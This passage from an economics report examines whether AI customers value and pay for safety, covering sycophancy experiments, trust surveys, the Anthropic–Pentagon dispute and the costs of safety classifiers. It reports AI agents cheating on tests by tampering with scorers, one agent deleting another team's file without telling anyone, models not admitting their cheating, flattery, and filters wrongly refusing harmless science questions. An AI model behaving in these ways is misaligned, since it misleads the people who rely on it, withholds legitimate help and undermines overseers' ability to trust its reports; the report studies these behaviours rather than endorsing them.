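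Honesty in personal advice also protects someone who isn't paying for it. Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine a dispute, read a supportive or disapproving response, and then write to the other person. Of those who read the disapproving response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the supportive one. A friend who never gets an apology bears some of the harm from sycophancy, so honesty has some features of external safety, and the user has less reason to pay for it.

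### What people bid for a more agreeable model

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these experiments to put a dollar value on models that differ in sycophancy. The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's earlier ratings and the third on the same ratings with adjustments for the individual user. The fourth received a description of the user in its instructions.

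Participants then bid between $0 and $10 for a week's subscription to each model. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which a price is drawn at random after the bid, and the bidder buys at that price only if they bid at least that much. Since the bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay, their best strategy is to bid exactly what the product is worth to them. In *PRISM-X*, however, the bids were hypothetical and no money changed hands, so the method couldn't remove hypothetical bias.

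| Model | Bid compared with the standard model, per week | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the individual user | +$0.43 | +$1.86 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +$0.33 | +$1.43 |
| Given a description of the user | −$0.22 | −$0.95 |

Training on people's ratings raised the models' sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale. It also made their answers longer, more specific and more like those of a friend. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after controlling for length and the other traits. On that estimate, sycophancy would account for about 1.1 of the 4 to 6 rating points that the trained models gained, and greater specificity for about twice as much. If bids rose in proportion to ratings, people were offering around 8 cents a week for the extra sycophancy.

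That estimate is rough, because another AI model scored the traits and people may have liked something else about the more flattering answers. Still, it suggests a provider would lose very little subscription revenue by removing that much sycophancy, especially if it kept the answers specific. People preferred flattery here but not in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, perhaps because Kirk and colleagues asked participants to discuss their values, controversial subjects and their emotional wellbeing.

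People in the experiment bid more for the model trained on everyone's ratings than for the standard one, but they did not write more to it or turn to it first more often. Across the experiment, people's behaviour matched their stated preferences only 30% to 39% of the time.

### Ethical principles without a price

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of values in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems. Each system displayed four of 11 ethical principles, such as fairness or privacy.

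Privacy came first on average, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm came fifth, and sustainability and solidarity came last. The differences were modest. The coefficients were 0.226 for privacy and zero for solidarity, which means about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity.

The averages hide large differences between people. Carroll and colleagues sorted the participants statistically into four groups. Each coefficient in the table measures how much a group values a principle compared with solidarity.

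| Group | Share of people | Privacy | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 2.08 |

A coefficient of 2.08 means that about 89% of the safety-conscious group would choose a system designed to avoid harm over one offering solidarity. The disengaged group would split almost evenly. Responsibility was the only principle that clearly affected the disengaged group's choices, and Carroll and colleagues see this as a possible sign that these people trust institutions to supervise AI. But people who clicked at random would also end up in this group, so 47% may overstate the share of users who don't care.

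A small provider could build a business on 8% of the market, and more easily on the 21% in either the safety-conscious or the privacy-centric group. It is unknown whether the provider could charge these users more, because the experiment did not include prices, and converting preferences into dollars requires dividing by a price coefficient.

The safety-conscious group was also probably not thinking about other people. Its members were more likely to be in the medical version of the experiment, where a harmful AI could injure the patient making the choice. In the bank loan version, avoiding harm mattered less and fairness ranked first. In both cases people favoured the principle that protected them. The two principles most clearly about other people, solidarity and sustainability, ranked last.

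### The missing price of external safety

No published experiment appears to measure what AI users would pay for external safety, such as resistance to misuse or testing for catastrophic risks. The studies above cover privacy, advertising, flattery and general principles, and almost all their dollar values are for private safety.

One of Zou's results suggests that some safety measures could make a product less attractive to users. Zou's respondents would pay most to avoid human review of their conversations, but a provider trying to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks may need staff to read suspicious ones. Zou gave no reason for the review, and respondents might have answered differently if they had been told that reviewers were looking for dangerous misuse.

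Without an estimate of what users would pay for external safety, we can't tell how much of its cost they would cover. People give to charity and buy fair-trade coffee, so they would probably pay something, though a purely selfish customer would pay almost nothing. The amount could be a few cents a month or several dollars. The evidence therefore doesn't show either that users refuse to pay for external safety or that a provider could fund it by charging a premium.

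It is unclear whether customers choose a safety-focused provider for its mission. Someone who pays for Claude may admire Anthropic's safety research or just want help with programming. Only an experiment that varied the safety work while keeping the model the same could separate the two motives.

Researchers would also need to distinguish users' willingness to pay one company for safety from their willingness to pay when every company must charge for it. A user might refuse to pay $1 a month for safety testing at one company because other companies would carry on as before. The same user might support a law that added $1 to every AI subscription, because the money would then buy much more protection. Low willingness to pay in the first case would be bad news for a provider acting alone, but would not show that the public opposes paying for safety.

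A convincing experiment would offer real subscriptions to the same model at randomly varied prices and with different commitments to external safety. It would also have to include the drawbacks, such as a misuse filter mistakenly blocking harmless biology questions, because people who would pay $1 for safety in principle might want a discount once they experience the inconvenience.

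## Whether buyers can recognise a safer provider and act on it

Customers who would pay for a safer model need to know which model is safer. If they can't tell, a careful provider earns nothing from its spending on safety, and a careless rival can make the same promises at a lower price.

### Akerlof's used cars

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers know whether their cars are sound and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

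The same could happen with AI. Suppose a careful assistant is worth $30 a month to a customer and costs $26 to provide, while a careless one is worth $20 and costs $18. The extra care costs $8 and is worth $10, so customers who could recognise it would pay for it. If they can't tell which assistants are careful, and half are, they will pay no more than $25, the average value. At that price the careful provider loses $1 a month per customer and the careless one makes $7. The careful provider has to cut back on care or leave the market, leaving customers with assistants worth $20.

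An AI provider, unlike someone selling a used car, chooses how safe its product will be and sells to the same customers month after month. Those customers can leave if they notice that the provider has let them down. Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name works because the company could lose a valuable reputation, but this too depends on somebody eventually discovering the product's true quality.

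Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, since a driver whose car runs well can't tell whether it needed the new part. Much of AI safety is similar. A user whose conversations have never leaked doesn't know whether the provider guarded them well or nobody tried to steal them.

### Which kinds of safety customers can see

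| Safety property | Visible before buying | Visible after use | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | Stated policy | Most advertisements, but not a sponsor's influence on an answer | The user |
| Accurate answers | Test scores | Errors in answers that the user checks | The user |
| Little flattery | A few test scores | Very little | The user and people they deal with |
| Agents that keep to their limits | Test scores | Damage that somebody notices | The user and others |
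| Confidentiality | Stated policy | Leaks that become public | The user |
| Resistance to misuse | Test scores | Only the harmless requests that filters block | Others |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | The provider's own reports | Nothing | Others |

The last two rows are external safety, and customers see only its drawbacks in daily use. Someone who tries two assistants for a week will learn which one blocks more harmless biology questions, but not which one has stopped more attackers. Trying products out therefore makes the provider with stronger misuse filters look worse.

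Even an agent's mistakes can be hard to see. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which a user asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed and did not report it. The user got the space they asked for and had no reason to complain.

Users can't reliably check what a model did by asking it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat in its tests. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that users without programming knowledge probably won't notice that an agent has overstepped until the damage has happened. Expert users can catch more, but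 close supervision takes up much of the time the agent should save.

### What users know about their assistants

Providers normally publish whether they train models on customers' conversations, but roughly 60% of the American users in Zou's survey did not know whether their own assistant's provider did. Knowledge of the policy also predicted protective behaviour better than concern did. Users who knew the policy had adopted 0.34 more of the five protective measures Zou asked about, such as temporary chats, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more.

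This is only a correlation, and people who care about privacy may be the ones who look up the policy. But it suggests that a provider with a better policy could gain something just by displaying it prominently, for example at sign-up. Customers would then know what the provider had promised, but they would still have to trust it to keep that promise.

### Trust and market share

Zou asked people to rank providers by trust, and Claude came out ahead in every pairwise comparison. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

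This is partly because many people never made the comparison. About a fifth of the users had not heard of Claude, and two thirds had not used it in the past month. The minority who ranked it probably knew it better than most. Others may trust Claude more and still use ChatGPT because it is familiar or does what they need.

Greater trust also did not go with more willingness to buy a subscription. About 23% of Claude's users paid for it with their own money, compared with 25% of ChatGPT's. Including plans bought by employers and schools, the figures were 34% for Claude and 32% for ChatGPT. These shares are weak evidence because they depend on what each company offers for free.

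Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. For ChatGPT, the figures were about 78% and 54%. Claude's users therefore trusted it about as much as ChatGPT's users trusted ChatGPT, but Claude had a weaker reputation among non-users.

Zou describes trust in Claude as earned through use, but acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether use creates trust or trusting people choose the product. Choice alone could produce the gap in trust between users and non-users. About 43% of the people who knew of Claude had used it in the past month. If use had no effect on trust, people who trusted Claude would need to be about two and a half times as likely to use it as people who did not (58% against 23%). That is quite plausible, especially as anyone who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped would count as a non-user.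 A fair test would give free subscriptions to randomly chosen people and compare their trust with everyone else's a few months later.

Even if using a product creates trust, that trust may have little to do with safety. People who use Claude and find its answers helpful and its tone pleasant may assume that the company is equally good at guarding their data.

Experience with AI does not seem to make people better at predicting what it will do, either. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 points to give to a stranger. Each point was worth a tenth of a cent. The participants then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%.

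People gave away 27 points on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32. It gave 49. He and colleagues scored the group's predictions on a scale where 0 means that people expected the model to choose exactly as they did and 1 means that they predicted its choice correctly. With unrounded figures, the score for this problem is

(31.7 − 27.3) ÷ (48.9 − 27.3) = 0.20

This was the best of the nine scores, and the worst was 0.08. Participants also projected their own characters onto the model, so generous participants expected it to be more generous. Participants with more AI experience predicted no more accurately than the rest.

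GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may behave more as people expect. The experiment was also about money, not safety. Still, someone who assumes that any AI will share their standards has little reason to look for a provider that trains its models more carefully. He and colleagues also show in theory that improving a model can leave such people worse off, because as its choices get closer to what they want, they may start handing over decisions they would still make better themselves.

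### Public safety scores

Independent tests could help buyers as a mechanic's inspection helps someone buying a used car, but they are still scarce. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own results on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data.

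One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. The table compares its results with those of two other tests. Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly, in results published in October and November 2026. AISI measured cheating on hacking exercises, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates. Lower is better in every row.

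| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks (Gray Swan) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance (Artificial Analysis) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Cheating on hacking exercises (AISI) | 12.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) | – |

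GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score for avoiding cheating and the worst for avoiding guessing. A company that wants agents to respect limits might choose it, while a researcher who needs a model to admit when it doesn't know might prefer Gemini. Anthropic's model cheated less than OpenAI's on hacking exercises, but both were older models and the work was different.

The guessing rates are also easy to misread, because they leave out the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose one model can't answer 10 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of those, while another can't answer 50 and guesses on 11%. Each gives about six false answers, although the first has a much higher guessing rate.

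Buyers cannot reliably infer these scores from a company's name. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. Someone who picked Anthropic for its reputation would have got a model with one of the lower cheating rates, though not the lowest. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

Publishing bad results can also count against a provider. According to Transformer, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found OpenAI's report of cheating by GPT-5.6 reassuring because it showed that the company could detect the cheating. A customer who saw only the headline would probably conclude that GPT-5.6 was less trustworthy than a model whose developer had published nothing.

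Large firms can hire people who understand these scores, so they stand to gain more from them than consumers do. Gray Swan's tracker is too new for anyone to know whether such results change what people buy.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave consumers something easier to judge than a test score. Anthropic was the only leading AI company approved for the American military's classified systems, and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traced the quarrel to January, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence contractor it worked with, whether the operation had involved Anthropic's AI.

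Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused, arguing in part that current models were too unreliable to run such weapons.

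On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained the same core limits Anthropic had asked for, but many users did not accept this. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

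Customers could not inspect the two companies' contracts, but they could see Anthropic lose one and OpenAI take its place. In economics, a signal is a costly act that reveals a hidden quality. Anthropic's refusal was a convincing signal because a company that did not care about the limits would have had no reason to give up the money. But the signal was about military use, so customers learned little from it about how often Claude makes things up.

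Users reacted immediately, according to daily estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's US downloads grew 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it became the most popular app in Apple's US store. It had ranked 124th a month earlier.

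Uninstalls rose fourfold, but from a low base, because few people uninstall an app on a normal day. ChatGPT's daily American users were only about 2% below the previous week's level. Even a small shift could transform Anthropic's consumer business, though, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

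The dispute was not the only reason for Claude's rise. According to 9to5Mac, Claude first entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, after its Super Bowl campaign against advertising in chatbots and two weeks before OpenAI's agreement. PushLeads, a marketing blog, notes that a boycott called QuitGPT began in early February over a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some people who deleted ChatGPT may have been protesting against OpenAI's politics more than supporting Anthropic's limits.

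### How long the shift lasted

*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Claude led daily American downloads from March 1 to March 5, and that ChatGPT led every day after that up to June, although by much less than before. Uninstalls stayed high for longer, peaking in the week of March 9 to 15 at about three times their usual level.

OpenAI replaced the users it lost. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, says in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the boycott, while Anthropic's rose sharply. He attributes this to the publicity drawing new people to AI assistants in general. By May, ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users.

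Claude kept much of its gain. Its US market share rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% in May 2026. Worldwide, it had 10.3% by the end of May, while ChatGPT had fallen from over 50% in January to 46.4%, according to *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026). Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose, to 27.7%, so ChatGPT would probably have lost share anyway.

Spending in Claude's mobile app grew faster than use. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (凤凰网, 2026) cites estimates by the app-data firm AppMagic that consumers spent $7.5 million in the app in January and $97.2 million in July. Claude's app earned about 3 cents for every dollar ChatGPT's app earned in January, and 31 cents in July. ChatGPT still had more downloads in July, with 77.8 million to Claude's 16.6 million.

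Nobody knows how much of this growth came from the dispute, because Anthropic also released better models over the same months and, by Huang's estimate, spent almost 13 times as much on American advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. If the dispute caused only a tenth of the growth in mobile revenue, that tenth would be worth about $9 million a month by July. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 22 months to match the most the Pentagon contract could have paid.

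Card payments by about 28 million American consumers give a less dramatic picture. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude's paying customers increased by about 75% between January and mid-May, with growth continuing after the spike in March. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that an earlier analysis of the same firm's data found subscriptions had already more than doubled by March. The later figure may be lower because the analyses started from different dates or because some new subscribers cancelled. In June, ChatGPT still kept a larger share of its new sign-ups than Claude did, though the gap was closing. No published data show how many of the people who switched at the end of February stayed.

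### Switching and paying

*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a paper on the strategies of AI companies, suggests that the surge supports Anthropic's long-standing claim that its mission and its market are aligned, and that this claim may be truer than critics assumed. That is partly right. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons mainly protect people other than the customer, so the episode is rare evidence from real behaviour that some users care about external safety.

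But these users could switch from ChatGPT to Claude without paying, because both have free versions. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let new users import their saved information from another assistant. Someone who switched gave up very little and could keep ChatGPT installed as well. The switching therefore doesn't show whether these users would pay $20 a month for a provider's principles or nothing at all.

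Some of the newcomers did pay. In-app subscription revenue at Claude rose by 28% on February 27 and 25% the next day, and most new subscribers in early 2026 chose the $20 plan. ChatGPT Plus costs the same, so anyone who switched from it to that plan paid no more than before. Claude's American mobile revenue per user also rose, from under 50 cents in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026). The dispute can't explain all of that growth, which began earlier. Anthropic has published no test of whether the people who joined in March 2026 would have stayed at a higher price.

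## What safety measures cost a provider

The less a safety measure costs, the less a provider depends on customers who will pay extra for it. The alignment tax includes research and most testing before release, which cost the same whether a model serves a thousand people or a hundred million, and the screening of requests, which costs more with every token. It also includes lost sales, since customers may go elsewhere if a model comes out late, refuses a harmless question, comes with data rules their lawyers can't accept, or lacks an ability they want.

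In standard theory, a fixed cost such as research lowers a provider's profit but doesn't change which price earns the most, so it gives the provider no reason to charge more. A per-token cost pushes the price up because it reduces the profit on each sale.

### Research and testing

Research is the hardest part to price, because much of it also improves the product, but one project gives a sense of scale. Anthropic guards some Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper second generation and has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If each of them had worked on it for a full year, at $1 million per person for pay and computing power, the total of $29 million would be less than 0.2% of Anthropic's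 revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same amount would be 29% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a year.

Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system, which would cost about $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Testing a whole model before release covers many more risks and costs more, but it is still a fixed cost that a large provider can spread over billions of requests. Published research helps smaller companies somewhat, since a rival can copy Anthropic's design without repeating the research behind it, but the rival would still have to train and test its own classifiers.

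### Delay

Delay may be the most expensive part of testing. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model five weeks behind in capability loses about 24% of its use, or roughly 5% per week. That estimate applies to a provider that is always behind. A temporary delay, such as OpenAI's pauses in training in August and September 2026, reduces sales only until the provider catches up.

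Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter for dangerous biology requests that was broad enough to also catch many harmless ones. Anthropic reasoned that waiting for a precise filter would delay the model's benefits to users, so it refined the filter after release.

The choice made commercial sense. Fable 5.1 came out about twelve weeks later and intervened in 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic had needed all twelve weeks to make that improvement, and had always delayed its models by that long, the same estimate implies that it would have lost nearly half of their use. Fable 5's interventions affected only some of its customers, because not all of them ask about biology.

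### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic has published unusually exact figures for the cost of screening. Those below come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| The same, per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |

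In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic noted that the first system's rise in refusals was not statistically significant, so the true rise could be lower than 0.38%. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead and refusals together limited how far the company could deploy the system.

The new system got cheaper in stages, although the first change made it dearer:

1. The first generation used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The researchers replaced them with a single classifier that reads each answer alongside the request. This worked better but cost 50% more.
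2. They added a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, to read everything first. It passes only about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. The cost is then 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of what it would be if the larger classifier read everything. With newer models and better engineering, the cost of screening fell 5.4-fold.
3. They replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude produces anyway while it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run, and the total fell about eightfold again.

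The researchers put the whole reduction at more than 40-fold. The figures fit together, since 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 is 0.9%.

The 1% figure applies to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model. The figure also covers only one category of danger. Fable 5 launched with filters for cybersecurity as well, and no comparable overhead figure is available for those.

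Still, the project shows how fixed research spending can replace a cost per token. Anthropic spent roughly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, judging by its revenue and Sacra's ratio of revenue to that spending. If half of that went to serving customers and every request passed through the classifiers, cutting the classifiers' overhead from 23.7% to 1% would save about $1.1 billion a quarter. A provider with a hundredth of the traffic would save about $11 million, which might not justify the same research.

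### Harmless requests refused

An average refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a few customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. A professional chemist might have found Claude useless even though a student would rarely have noticed the filter. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so a provider can avoid some of them by spending more on compute.

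Fable 5's filters were much broader than the 0.05% suggests. At launch, Anthropic expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and said it had tuned them conservatively. The two percentages are not comparable, because a session can contain many requests and some of the interventions were justified.

Independent tests reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* show how much the filters can lower a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took it from second place to 94th. If the lower score counts every blocked question as wrong, the filters blocked about 40% of them. The filters had far less effect on a broader test of agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and 17.6% of those that the filters diverted to the older Opus 4.8. Its overall score was 22.0%, which implies that the filters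 diverted about 15% of the tasks and lowered its score by less than a percentage point. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so even this small loss widened its lead over Fable 5.

Some of this cost comes from imprecise refusals rather than from caution itself. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, tested Claude models on both toxin sequences and harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many of the toxins, 76%, but only 7% of the harmless sequences. A biologist would much rather use Opus, which protects the public almost as well.

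### Data retention and Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 to detect attacks that unfold over many sessions and accounts, in which each request looks innocent on its own. Anthropic presents the rule as its own decision, although Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had attributed it to regulators. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, and that customers could not opt out.

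The rule put off business customers. A day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. That admission is stronger evidence than a rival's complaint because Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, though it was also introducing a solution.

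How much business Anthropic lost is much less clear. Mowshowitz attributes its weak third quarter partly to data retention, but also to unpopular versions of Opus and a strong new model from OpenAI. Fable 5 was also expensive. In July it accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent with Anthropic. Suppose the retention rule had halved demand for Fable 5. Without the rule, these businesses would have spent another 11.4% on the model, but much of that money would have replaced spending on Opus, which customers could still use on their old terms. Anthropic's net loss would have been less than a tenth of its revenue from this group. Banks and hospitals probably reacted more strongly than the average business in Ramp's data.

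Anthropic redesigned the system with more than 100 customers to address the problem. Under the new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for patterns of misuse and alerts the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee reads it. The scheme entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

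The retreat that Willing (2026) describes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was only partial. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can have their data deleted immediately until the new scheme is ready for them. During that time Anthropic is less likely to spot an attack spread over several sessions, so it temporarily gave up some external safety to win these customers back. Competition probably hastened the change, since The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

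### Capability left out on purpose

A developer that releases a model's parameters can't screen what people do with it on their own machines, but one alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that this cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot had reason to do this because, according to The Decoder, British and American government testers had found that the previous model, Kimi K3, helped with offensive hacking without refusing.

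Removing the material doesn't raise the cost of a token, and most customers would never notice it. Customers who do defensive security work would notice, because the model now fails 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. A closed provider could have offered them a separate version or looser limits, as Google and Anthropic do. A hacking score doesn't show whether the removal also made Kimi worse at ordinary programming.

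Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the possible improvement over Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 points, from a baseline of 33%). Even a security firm comparing the two versions would have seen a large improvement. But the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, so the public got only modest protection.

### From overhead to lost sales

Suppose compute makes up half of a provider's price and screening adds 24% to compute. If the provider passes on the whole cost, then

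price rise = compute's share of the price × extra compute = 0.5 × 24% = 12%

and use changes by a factor of

(1 + price rise)^elasticity

The table applies this to three elasticities discussed earlier: −1.11 from hosts of the same open-weight model, −1.88 from the discount on GPT-5.6 Terra, and −0.11 from Lisk's estimates for all products together.

| Extra compute | Price rise | Loss of use at −1.11 | Loss of use at −1.88 | Loss if every provider does the same (−0.11) |
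|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 12% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

A provider acting alone could lose between an eighth and a fifth of its usage with the first generation of classifiers. With the second generation, it would lose 0.5% to 1%, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. A law requiring every provider to screen would therefore make a big difference to a provider using first-generation classifiers, but almost none to one using the second generation.

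The provider could also absorb the cost. If the price is $10 per million tokens and $5 of that covers compute, the 24% overhead adds $1.20. If the price stays the same and compute is the only cost of serving, gross profit per million tokens falls 24%, from $5 to $3.80. If the provider passes the cost on instead, it still makes $5 per million tokens but sells 12% to 19% fewer tokens, so its total gross profit falls by less at either elasticity.

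These elasticities are only rough guides. They describe developers who use OpenRouter, who switch unusually easily, and neither measures how customers respond when a closed provider raises its prices slightly and permanently. Subscribers would see no change unless the provider raised its monthly fee or tightened its limits.

Compute's share of the price is also uncertain, and may be less than half. Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure, including the development of new models, was about 58% of its third-quarter revenue. Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated a 73% margin for open-weight developers. If the provider had the same margin, compute would be at most 27% of the price, and the 24% overhead would raise the price by up to 6.5%.

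The calculation also leaves out refusals, which can cost customers more than the compute does. Suppose a request costs $0.10 and a wrong refusal wastes $5 of an employee's time. The 12% price rise then costs the customer 1.2 cents per request, and a refusal rate of 0.38% costs another 1.9 cents. For a chemist whose requests are refused 26% of the time, refusals cost $1.30 per request, thirteen times the request's price. A safety-focused provider may therefore keep more specialist customers by improving its filters' precision than by reducing their cost.

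### When safety work helps sales

Some safety work pays for itself by making a model more reliable. If a business task costs $1.00 and a mistake costs the business $30, a 12% price rise is worth paying when it prevents at least four mistakes per thousand tasks (0.004 × $30 = $0.12). Stopping an agent from deleting the wrong files could easily prevent more than that, and the alignment tax for that customer would then be negative.

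*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds a formal model on this idea. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has reason to pay the provider for extra safety training. Tsoy assumes that such training never makes an AI model less useful, which is optimistic given Fable 5's biology filter. The formal model also excludes catastrophic risks.

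Monitoring for misuse can help customers as well as outsiders. Anthropic's new safeguards look for stolen passwords and for agents that go beyond their instructions, either of which could seriously harm the company using Claude. A Cisco engineer quoted by Pogorelec said that combining data control with safety was critical to wider adoption in security-sensitive organisations. Another customer told Anthropic that the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not.

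The customers who praised the service helped design it, and Anthropic published their praise, so they are not neutral. They were also partly welcoming the removal of an obstacle that Anthropic's own retention rule had created in June. But large firms already wanted help monitoring their agents, and if they use a rival that offers no monitoring, they have to build it themselves. Anthropic provides the service for free, so any return has to come from customers using Claude for more of their work.

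## Economic models of competition and safety investment

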